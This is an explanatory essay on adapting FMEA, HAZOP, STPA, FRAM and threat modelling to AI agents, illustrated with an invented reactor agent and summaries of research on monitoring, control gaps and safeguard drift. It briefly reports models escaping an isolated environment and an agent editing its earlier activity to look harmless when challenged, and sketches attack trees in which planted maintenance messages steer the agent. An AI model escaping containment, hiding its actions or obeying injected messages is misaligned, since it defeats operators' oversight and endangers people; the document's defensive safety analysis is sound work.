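*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to agents by using it to sort alarms from a running system, instead of doing it on paper at the design stage. It rates severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long). Severity has four levels, taken from a US military safety standard. "Catastrophic" and "critical" findings go to people, and the system handles most of the rest automatically.

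The researchers tested an agent that did part of an audit, checking a company's documents for bills missing from its accounts. They generated a set of ten documents for each of 120 fictional companies. For 100 companies they ran the agent twice, once on clean documents and once with a single planted error, and for the other 20 they ran it only on clean documents, making 220 runs in total. They chose an agent with two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and its cross-checking step received no other documents to check against.

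Eight monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the system sent 243 of them, about one in 43, to people to examine. Of those 243, 220 came from a single monitor that compared the number of documents expected with the number processed, and only 23 came from the others. The simulator had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system, so it expected 20 documents when there were 10. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

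It isn't clear that those 23 deserved more attention than the others. The researchers suggested a severity level for each monitor beforehand, and the results follow those levels exactly, so the reduction mostly reflects how often each monitor fired. They didn't test probability or exposure, which they say require information from real deployments.

The more useful result is that the monitors behaved the same way whether or not the documents contained a planted error, because the invoice defect produced the same large number of findings in both cases. Someone watching this agent for accounting mistakes would have learned nothing about them until an engineer fixed the defect. A conventional FMEA might have helped, since "the cross-checker receives no documents" is a simple failure mode that a team could write down before the first run. Boston and colleagues sensibly advise companies to start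 monitoring early. But they add that the first thing monitoring finds is the most important thing to fix, which is hard to reconcile with 220 findings about files that didn't matter.

### Where the failure modes come from

Engineers can draw on decades of repair records to list a pump's failure modes. Researchers are building similar lists for agents from traces, the logs of agents' trajectories.

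The best-known list of failure modes is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from seven popular multi-agent frameworks, with six expert annotators. Its 14 failure modes fall into three categories: system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. They include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too soon. The dataset has 1,642 traces, but a language model labelled most of them, and the agents ran on older models from around the time of GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list is exhaustive.

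An FMEA team could copy these modes into its first column and work out what effect each would have at the reactor. "Fails to ask for clarification", for example, fits the message "seal replaced", which doesn't name a pump. But the team shouldn't assume that every listed mode causes failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that with Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. At the reactor, it is good practice to read the cooling flow twice, but not to send "raise the feed by 5%" twice.

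The number of traces examined also affects which failures are found. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category, but on average only about 81% of the detailed types. Samples of 500 contained about 95%, and samples of 2,000 about 99%. The rarest types included misreading a tool's output, which could be one of the most dangerous failures at a chemical plant. These percentages are relative to the types found in the full set, so they don't account for failures that never occurred in the 3,211 runs.

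Lists of failure modes don't transfer perfectly between systems either. MAST comes from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that act for different people and keep private information. Some of their failures had no counterpart in MAST, while MAST modes such as a lost conversation history didn't arise. If the maintenance contractor had its own agent exchanging messages with the plant's agent, the plant would need both lists. The labels are also uncertain. When *MAESTRO* gave several language models the same outputs and correct answers, the models sometimes disagreed about which failure had occurred. A team should therefore be wary of basing occurrence ratings on counts of automatically labelled failures.

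Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, consider agents that a single organisation configures and controls. They describe six failure modes:

- Errors cascade from one agent to the next.
- Agents misinterpret messages, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same input, which the report calls monoculture collapse.
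- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do.
- Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, but the combined result is bad.

Suppose the plant adds a second agent to approve changes to the feed. If both agents run on the same model, both may take "seal replaced" to be about the wrong pump. An ordinary FMEA might still list the second agent as a safeguard against the first one's mistakes. Reid and colleagues' list is most useful for catching such false reassurance, which an analysis of one failure at a time tends to miss.

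The report leaves severity out because it depends on where an organisation uses the agents, so people who know that setting have to assess it. To estimate how often failures happen, the report recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm that a failure could do.

### The objection that agents have no fixed steps

HAZOP and FMEA both work through a list of steps or parts that exists before the analysis begins. Each item needs a known intent so that analysts can tell what counts as a deviation. But an agent generates its steps at run time, often for a goal its designers never saw. If this is right, a team can analyse only the trajectories it imagines, and the completed worksheet will look more thorough than it is.

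The claim about fixed steps is well founded. The New South Wales Department of Planning says that a HAZOP needs a full description of the process, and that the information should be complete and up to date. In the FMEA procedure in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the team also draws the process as a flowchart before scoring anything. A team cannot draw that flowchart for a plan the agent has not yet written.

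Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that conventional hazard analysis relies on a finite list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", whereas people can ask a household robot for anything in ordinary language. Dangers also come from combinations of functions. In their example, a robot is delivering hot soup when a child who was playing nearby runs in front of it. The robot makes an emergency stop, which prevents a collision, but the soup spills and scalds the child. An analyst who considered "deliver" and "stop" separately could approve both and miss this danger.

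Their system, ARGOS, runs a new analysis for each instruction. It picks out the important elements, such as the child and the delivery, and looks up their physical properties in a rule base written by experts. A language model then works out how up to three of these elements could interact to cause harm. ARGOS uses the results to write safety requirements that account for the robot's abilities and the relevant safety standards. For the soup, it limits how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

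ARGOS produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, ARGOS averaged 7.26 out of 10. The same language model without the rule base averaged 6.43, or 5.29 when prompted to reason step by step about the physics. The reviewers complained that the step-by-step version was repetitive. In one case about carrying hot water, it produced six variations of the same slipping accident.

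This is moderate evidence that looking up physical properties helps. Scores varied by more than two points within each method, and the reviewers judged written scenarios, not accidents or near misses with real robots. ARGOS takes open-ended instructions but still relies on two fixed lists, the rule base the experts wrote in advance and the robot's finite list of capabilities, so the result doesn't show that fixed lists are useless.

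### Analysing tools instead of steps

Analysts can examine what the agent is able to do instead of predicting what it will do. The reactor's agent might write a huge number of different plans, but it can change only the feed, the cooling and the maintenance date. The three worksheet rows above already take this approach, so none of them depends on knowing the plan. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use a similar checklist, taken from STPA, to check whether each control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early.

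Human operators also improvise, and HAZOP teams have long had to consider that an operator might do something inappropriate, even though they have no script of the operator's actions. If the objection means that nobody can analyse a system whose controller chooses its own steps, it would also rule out this analysis of human operators.

The reply works less well for intent. A team can state the feed command's purpose and set a maximum, but whether a particular increase was appropriate depends on the situation and on what the operators wanted. Limits on postponing maintenance are even harder to set. A two-hour delay may be harmless and a two-week delay reckless, but the right limit depends on the state of the pump. The team can replace "the agent postpones maintenance sensibly" with "the agent may postpone a cooling repair once, by at most a day", but this rule will sometimes block a reasonable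 decision. The team also needs other methods to examine sequences in which every step is acceptable but the combination isn't.

The reply fails altogether for tools that are too general. If the agent can run any command on the plant's control computer, "run a command" is one node with no useful intent, and the guide word "other than" covers almost everything a computer can do. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests had open internet access, so they could use the same tool to look up documentation or to deceive a stranger. Hong and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis is limited by the system boundaries analysts draw at the start. For an agent, the boundary should include everything it can technically reach, not just what it is permitted to reach, since OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

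An incomplete analysis can still be worth doing. Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that listing and quantifying every risk is impractical for systems built on language models, especially when attackers adapt. They recommend methods that don't need such a list, including HAZOP and a version of FMEA. This is a good argument for using the methods, but it means giving up HAZOP's traditional claim to completeness. The New South Wales guidelines describe HAZOP as exploring "every conceivable way" that operation could deviate from the design.

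How much of the analysis a team can complete depends largely on the tools it gives the agent. An afternoon might be enough to analyse a tool that sets the feed to between 0 and 10 litres a minute, but the team would never finish analysing one that can run any command. If the agent needs the general tool for only three tasks, the engineers can replace it with three narrow tools and analyse those. They should also repeat the analysis whenever someone adds a tool or widens a permission, even if the model stays the same.

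## Unsafe control actions and safeguards that weaken over time

In HAZOP and FMEA, analysts examine a system's nodes or parts more or less one at a time. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the commands that people and machines give and identify when each command would be dangerous. This suits agents because an agent could blow up the reactor with a series of reasonable-looking commands while every pump and sensor worked. Two related methods help with the people and rules around the agent. Analysts use one to check whether somebody is responsible for each safeguard, and the other to find safeguards that weaken through ordinary use.

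### Accidents without a broken part

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in 1999. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors also normally triggered when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had clearly failed.

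Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. Engineers prevent it by making the parts more reliable or by putting a barrier between two events. STPA is based on a different theory, Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this theory, somebody or something has to keep a system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a valve breaks, but also because a command comes late, a reading is missing, or two operators each assume that the other is watching.

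Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse parts separately only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them. An agent breaks the second condition by design, because every tool result goes back into the model and affects the next command.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can also be a controller and a controlled process at the same time. The reactor's agent controls the feed, and the operators control the agent. Both can do their jobs as designed and still leave the plant in a hazardous state. For example, the operators might set a Friday deadline assuming the agent will object if the pump can't keep up, while the agent plans its batches as if the operators had already checked the pump. Barrett and colleagues analyzed a simple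 arrangement, so their work doesn't yet cover several agents sharing a plant or a system that changes its own training.

### The four stages of STPA

STPA begins with losses and hazards. The people with a stake in the plant list what they value and turn each value into a loss, and the analysts work back to the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise stopping at about seven to ten hazards and leaving individual parts out of them. A hazard like "the pump fails" would draw everyone's attention to pumps before they had looked at anything else. For the reactor, two hazards are enough to show the method:

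- The reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it.
- The tank contains more unreacted material than the cooling could handle if it all reacted.

Negating a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the reaction must not produce heat faster than the cooling removes it". Analysts usually add a second constraint in case the first fails. If the reaction does produce heat faster than the cooling removes it, something must detect this and stop the reaction before the tank bursts.

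In the second stage, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The operators are at the top, with the agent below them and the feed pump, cooling valve and maintenance calendar below the agent. The shutdown system has its own line to the feed. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is how it chooses commands, and a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A person's process model is what that person believes, while an agent's is roughly whatever the text it has read so far implies about the plant, for example that the pump can wait until Saturday.

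Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a flaw. The agent can postpone a repair, and if nothing tells the operators when it does, the diagram will show a decision that nobody above the agent can see. An arrow from the operators to the agent means only that they can instruct it, not that it will obey. The later stages cover what happens if the instruction arrives late or the agent ignores it.

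The third stage looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. STPA distinguishes four types.

| Type | Unsafe control action at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't cut the feed when the cooling flow drops |
| Given | The agent postpones the pump repair when the next batch needs a faster feed |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent raises the cooling only after the reaction has begun to outrun it |
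| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent keeps the cooling high after the tank has gone cold, with the feed still running |

Each row needs a context because an action such as "the agent postpones the repair" is unsafe only in some circumstances. If it were always unsafe, the agent shouldn't have that command at all. The context can include earlier actions, so STPA can deal with sequences in which every step looks acceptable. For example, postponing the repair and running a slightly faster feed are each acceptable alone, but the second row of the table lists the combination as unsafe.

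Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a command is either given or not, and a given command can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim doesn't extend to contexts, and a real plant has far more of these than anyone could list. An analyst who never considers a faster feed together with a postponed repair will leave that row out of the table, even if the table has a column for every type.

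STPA also keeps an unsafe control action on the list when a safeguard already exists. Most of the entries in the table therefore stay, even though the shutdown system is meant to stop the feed in those cases. Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA is a worst-case method and that the safeguard might not work when needed. They add that nobody would deliberately design a controller to give dangerous commands just because a backup was available.

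In the fourth stage, analysts identify loss scenarios, which are the reasons each unsafe control action might happen or a correct command might fail to take effect. In the handbook's main example, a computer applies an aircraft's brakes after landing. When the anti-skid function releases and reapplies the brakes, the wheel-speed reading can briefly drop to zero. The computer's process model then represents the aircraft as stopped, so the computer doesn't brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

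A similar scenario could explain the postponed repair. A technician writes on Monday that the pump's seal is leaking a little but the flow is fine. On Tuesday the agent raises the feed. On Wednesday it rereads Monday's message and postpones the repair, although the technician judged the pump at a slower feed. The message was true, the sensor works and the agent read both correctly. Without this scenario, a team could easily miss the requirement that a technician's assessment of the pump expires whenever the feed rises above the rate at which it was made.

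### When nobody can read the control algorithm

The fourth stage is harder for a controller that learned its behaviour. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional brake computer and work out why it would fail to brake. A neural network's choices come from millions of numbers or more, and nobody can yet reliably identify a rule like "postpone repairs near a deadline" from them.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) changed the method to cope with this. They studied a simulated drone that carries packages through a forest. Its controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, route planning and motor control, so an analyst can draw how they command one another. This drone had a single network that turned sensor readings directly into actions.

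The controller had little internal structure to diagram, so the researchers divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They applied the four types of unsafe control action to each phase as a whole. For example, "not given" became a failure to avoid an obstacle while approaching it. To find loss scenarios, they ran experiments instead of reasoning about a diagram. For obstacle avoidance, they placed a tree between the drone and its target, then added wind.

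| Wind speed | Flights in which the drone got past the tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The most useful result is that the drone came closer to obstacles than the required 0.25 metres even in still air, where it never failed. A tester who counted only successes would have given it a perfect score, although it had repeatedly entered the hazardous state that the analysis was meant to prevent. A gust or a slightly wider tree could have caused a crash on one of those flights.

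Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. That seems too generous, given the distance violations and the failures at 4.5 m/s. The tests were also small. The researchers flew 20 flights in still air, and a drone that fails 14% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 20.

The researchers then fed the findings back into training by adding stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close. They leave the results to future work, so it isn't known whether the retraining helped. They also acknowledge that the tests show which conditions accompany failures but don't explain what happens inside the network, and that the tests could miss rare cases entirely.

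An agent built on a language model doesn't need all of these changes. Its tool calls are separate and visible, so analysts can still draw the reactor's control structure and list the agent's commands. The use of experiments in the fourth stage does carry over. The plant's engineers could run the agent in a simulator, delay a flow reading by 20 minutes, make a maintenance message ambiguous or slow down a valve, and record how close the tank came to producing more heat than it could lose. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, because the limits would describe only the version they tested.

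### An appointment in the wrong email

Once analysts know which commands are dangerous, they still have to stop the agent from giving them, and they may be able to do that without knowing why it would. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with separate tools for listing events, changing an event and sending an email.

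The user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, the user agrees, and the agent sends an email about the change that reveals details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work. The leak comes from using them together, because the agent reads the details with one tool and repeats them with another.

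Doshi and colleagues start, as STPA does, with the people affected. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value hearing about changes in time, so another loss is a late notice. These lead to two requirements:

- Emails about an event contain only its essential details, and no private information unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else who is attending.

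A language model will probably follow these requirements most of the time, but software can't check whether a detail is "essential". Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a rule that software can check. The privacy requirement becomes a rule on data flow. An event's details are private from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. The notification requirement becomes a rule on the order of tool calls. One email to every attendee must directly follow each call that changes an event.

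The data-flow rule comes down to simple set arithmetic. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read $x$. Only the user may read the appointment, while the user and Bob may both read the meeting. If the agent writes an email using both, then

$$R(\text{email}) = \{\text{user}\} \cap \{\text{user}, \text{Bob}\} = \{\text{user}\}$$

Bob isn't in the resulting set, so the software blocks the email to him. The block doesn't depend on what the disease is or why anyone would want to keep it secret. A second language model checking the email for sensitive content would have to classify the disease as sensitive, and might not.

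But the rule can easily be too strict. The agent read the whole calendar before writing the email, and a language model's output could depend on any text it has read. If the rule is taken literally, even an email that says only "the meeting is now at 3 pm" derives from the appointment. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it drafts the email, so that the set calculation gives the right result for harmless messages.

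They sort the agent's possible actions into four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private details going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email after all |

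The tiers let a company choose how much freedom to give the agent. They also keep confirmation requests rare, which matters because people who receive too many get used to them and stop paying attention. Someone still has to check that the tiers don't conflict. For example, Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that would forbid the agent from sending any email after it has listed the calendar's events. An agent that has to list the events to find a clash could then never send the notices that the mustlist requires.

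The software also needs information about which data are private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that currently makes this information optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the software could ask the user. At the reactor, messages from outside contractors could be labeled "untrusted", and a rule could prevent the agent from raising the feed based on such a message alone. A company can probably rely on the labels of tools it built itself, but labels on tools from unknown developers would need some kind of certification.

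Like the narrow reactor tools, the rules work best for agents with a specific job. Doshi and colleagues accept that the rules will make some agents less useful.

### What the Alloy check proved

To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the agent's tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set size for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email when the rules were not in force, but none when they were. Harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants, were still possible, so the rules did not prevent leaks simply by blocking everything.

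Within its limits, this is better evidence than a test of the agent would be. Alloy covered every sequence in its range, including ones that a language model might produce once in a million runs and that a test, which only samples the agent's behavior, could miss. The size limit probably matters little for an agent with three tools, since most flaws in a design this small should show up in short sequences. Still, Doshi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that violations "cannot occur with the given tools".

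The larger gap is between the model that Alloy checked and a working calendar. In that model, every label was correct and nothing could get around the rules. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to intercept an agent's real tool calls, and they list that and trials on real tools as future work. If the user types "moved because of my clinic visit" into the shared description of the meeting, the rules allow Bob to read it. The notification rule ensures that an email goes out, but not that it gives the right time. Bob can also infer from the move itself that something came up at noon, which no rule about the text of an email can prevent.

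### Missing roles and late commands at an AI company

Rules like these depend on people to write them, update them and step in when they fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes those people in its analysis of a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) earlier applied STPA to a similar internal agent.

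The company in the newer study is generic. The researchers put it together from public documents and assumed that it already had substantial safeguards. It monitors its agents, people normally review the agents' code before it is merged into the company's codebase, and at least some agents run in restricted environments. The researchers were most concerned with loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

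Carlucci and colleagues began with a method called systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA). Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, devised STECA for aerospace projects that exist only as a concept of operations, a general description of how a system is supposed to run. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from company safety frameworks and reports, California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. They then checked it for commands that nobody gives, controllers that get no feedback, and responsibilities that don't fit together.

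They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe the safeguards closest to the agent in some detail, but are vaguer about who is in charge of them. Four tasks have no named owner:

- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting the model
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

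The documents describe the software that restricts the agent's commands, but not who writes the list of permitted commands. Reviewers look at each code change separately, so the list could grow one sensible exception at a time without anyone assessing it as a whole.

The researchers also report that a named officer can expand the use of a model, by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has a matching power to reduce it. This is slightly overstated, because their own list of control relationships gives the same officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, the documents do not name anyone who can withdraw a model that is already in use, which is arguably the most important power in an emergency.

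None of this shows that any real company lacks these roles. Carlucci and colleagues note that an owner may exist without being publicly identified. They treat each unknown as a question the company should answer, which seems fair for legal duties such as the risk summaries.

The STPA control structure has three controllers (a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent) above the company's codebase. In the highlighted unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the signal sits in a queue, or because the team sees the problem at once but needs someone else's approval. In both cases the team gives the right command and the shutdown mechanism works.

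The delay can be long compared with the agent's speed. At the company in the study, a person reviews an agent's session about 30 minutes after it ends. If a second agent starts making the same mistake during that time and runs one command every ten seconds, it can run up to 180 commands before anyone looks. By then, other software may have picked up the harmful code and passed it on, so stopping the agent would not undo the damage. The reactor has the same problem, since stopping the feed does nothing about the unreacted material already in the tank.

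Carlucci and colleagues' remedy is a constraint that oversight must be faster than any safety-relevant action. If it isn't, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. This constraint addresses the hazard of an agent that works faster than people can intervene. Oddly, they link the late shutdown to other hazards, including safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, but not to this one. The researchers say that other analysts might well have made these links differently.

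For the STPA, a language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance of a language model grouped them into 35 types. The researchers chose not to rank their findings because a ranking would need data on how often things go wrong, which companies don't publish. That is better than inventing numbers, but it gives a safety team no indication of which of the 35 types to address first.

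### How ordinary work wears down safeguards

Both of these methods are used to find flaws in the design, such as a missing role or a slow channel. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to study what can happen even when the design is sound and everyone does their job. *Introduction to FRAM*, on the method's website, attributes both failures and successes to the variability of everyday work. For example, a reviewer who skims routine changes saves time but occasionally misses a flaw. Several such variations can coincide and reinforce one another, hence the "resonance" in the method's name.

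According to the *FRAM Handbook* (2018), a FRAM analyst describes a system's activities, called functions, without first deciding how they are organised or what causes what. Each function has up to six aspects. The table shows these aspects for the step where the company checks the agent's code and merges it into the codebase.

| Aspect | Meaning | Checking and merging the code |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A proposed change |
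| Output | The result | The updated codebase |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automatic tests are available |
| Resource | What it uses while it runs | Reviewers' time |
| Control | What regulates it | Review rules and the monitor's risk score |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | The release schedule |

Two functions are connected when the output of the first serves as a different aspect of the second. For example, the monitoring function produces the risk score that should regulate the merge. But monitoring happens after the agent's session has ended, so the score may arrive after the code has been merged. In that case, the reviewer decides without the score even though everyone has followed the rules.

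Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions in this way and found four patterns. One, which they call correlated control drift, begins with the function that sets the company's policies. Those policies regulate the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors all at once. Over weeks and months, people make small adjustments. They grant an exception so that a project can finish, and leave it in place afterwards. They delete a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the number of changes to review goes up, and nobody rewrites the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade.

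Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but they all loosen control because they respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines, false alarms and growing trust in the agent. Suppose the reviewers and the monitors each miss one harmful change in ten, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss one in a hundred. If drift makes each of them miss three in ten, together they miss nine in a hundred. If they have also come to overlook the same things, they could together miss as many as thirty in a hundred, which is thirty times the original rate, although each check's own miss rate has only tripled.

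Chemical plants have drifted in much the same way. At Bhopal, for example, the refrigeration and flare were idle. At the invented reactor, the operators might raise an alarm limit because the alarm keeps waking staff at night, and later let the agent postpone repairs by three days instead of one. A hazard analysis from the first month would still list both safeguards, even though they had since weakened.

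The other patterns are less gradual or less obvious. A new model can make the monitoring rules immediately out of date. Reviewers can gradually come to judge the agent's later work against its own earlier code and tests. They also read the agent's explanation of a change together with the code, so even a careful reviewer may end up checking whether the code fits the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. The researchers dropped two further ideas, one of which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. Reporting this is useful because it shows that the method can rule out suspected problems.

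FRAM and STPA differ less than the study suggests. Leveson and Thomas already list control algorithms that become inadequate over time as a cause of unsafe commands, and in one of Carlucci and colleagues' own STPA scenarios, people get used to warning signs that have so far proved harmless. FRAM's contribution is to examine how safeguards are connected. An STPA team that goes through unsafe control actions one by one could note that the reviewers and the monitors are both drifting without asking whether they are drifting for the same reason.

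FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work. They therefore can't say whether the drift is happening at any company, or how fast. They also left reviewers' time out of the detailed model because they treated it as always available, even though the drift depends partly on reviewers having too little of it. Finally, they had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, because an agent's output varies as much as a person's but is produced at machine speed.

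A company could check for drift with numbers it probably already has. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the volume of agent-written code compared with what reviewers can handle. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because a detailed list of exceptions would also help intruders. For the reactor, the equivalents would be the number of postponed repairs, the age of the oldest one, and the number of times someone has changed an alarm limit.

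FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that nobody is working against the controls. Carlucci and colleagues state this limit, and none of their four patterns requires a scheming agent. But the agent in the AI Security Institute's tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, which is hard to describe as ordinary variation. People can also exploit a weakened safeguard deliberately. For example, a dismissed contractor who learns that the night shift has started ignoring an alarm could use that knowledge to cause an accident.

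## Attackers and the paths an agent opens to them

A worn pump, a fast feed and an ignored alarm may rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker can bring them together. Security specialists prepare for such attacks with threat modelling. It is a good way to find the paths an agent opens to attackers, but it can miss harm that nobody intended.

### Threat modelling step by step

The analysts begin by listing the assets, which are the things worth protecting. At the reactor these include the tank, the people near it, the recipe and the agent's login to the control software. The login is an asset only because anyone who obtains it can reach the others.

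They then draw how information moves through the plant and mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Maintenance messages cross such a boundary because outside contractors write them and the agent acts on them. The places where something can cross are called entry points. The reactor's entry points include the message system, the sensor cables, the operators' screen and updates from the model's developer.

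Next, the analysts consider who might use those entry points. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents written with Sajad Homayoun, lists five kinds of adversary:

- an outsider who can talk to the agent directly
- someone who controls material that the agent reads
- someone who tampers with a component before its owner installs it
- an insider, such as a developer
- an attacker who has taken over an outside service that the agent relies on.

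The dismissed contractor controls material that the agent reads, and may need no other access. An attack path connects an entry point to an asset through a series of steps, each relying on a weakness. For each path, the analysts choose a mitigation that blocks at least one step and check that no other path bypasses it.

### STRIDE's six categories

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a blog post by the security company Bishop Fox. The name is an acronym for six categories of threat. Analysts consider each category at each part of the diagram, much as a HAZOP team applies guide words to each node.

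| Category | What the attacker undermines | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Knowing who someone is | An outsider posts a message under a technician's name |
| Tampering | Correct data | Someone alters the cooling-flow reading before the agent receives it |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | A contractor denies writing a message, and the log can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | Secrecy | The agent's reason for a postponement reveals the recipe to contractors |
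| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages keeps the agent busy while the flow drops |
| Elevation of privilege | Limits on what each person may do | A contractor who may only write messages gets the feed changed |

Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another, so it is hard to decide on which side of a trust boundary to draw it. The company also argues that STRIDE doesn't work for agents, because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. This seems too strong, since analysts normally check a process against all six STRIDE categories, and drawing the agent as a process therefore doesn't leave any out.

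STRIDE also gives little help with where to look for threats. "Elevation of privilege" describes the contractor's case fairly well, but an analyst who learned the method on ordinary software might never suspect that a sentence in a maintenance message could cause it.

### An attack tree for the reactor

Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and each level below it lists ways to achieve the level above. Some branches are alternatives, while others have to succeed together. A short tree for the reactor, with a maintenance message as the entry point, might look like this:

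- The tank explodes. This requires both A and B.
  - A: The reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. Either of these is enough:
    - A1: A message leads the agent to raise the feed beyond what the worn pump can handle, and no other software refuses the increase.
    - A2: A message leads the agent to keep postponing the pump's repair until the pump fails.
  - B: The shutdown system doesn't stop the reaction. Either of these is enough:
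    - B1: The system fails despite regular testing.
    - B2: The system has a fault that a test would have found, but a message led the agent to postpone the test.

The tree shows which paths each mitigation leaves open. Software that rejects feed increases when the cooling flow is low blocks A1 but not A2, where the feed is already high when the pump fails.

B2 is more worrying. The worksheets and tables so far have relied on the fact that the agent can't command the shutdown system. But if the agent's maintenance calendar includes that system's tests, someone who can write messages could weaken both the cooling and the last safeguard. The plant should take those tests off the agent's calendar.

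Analysts sometimes put a cost to the attacker on each step. The attacker picks the cheapest alternative but has to pay for every step that must succeed together:

$$\text{cost}(X \text{ or } Y) = \min(\text{cost}(X), \text{cost}(Y)) \qquad \text{cost}(X \text{ and } Y) = \text{cost}(X) + \text{cost}(Y)$$

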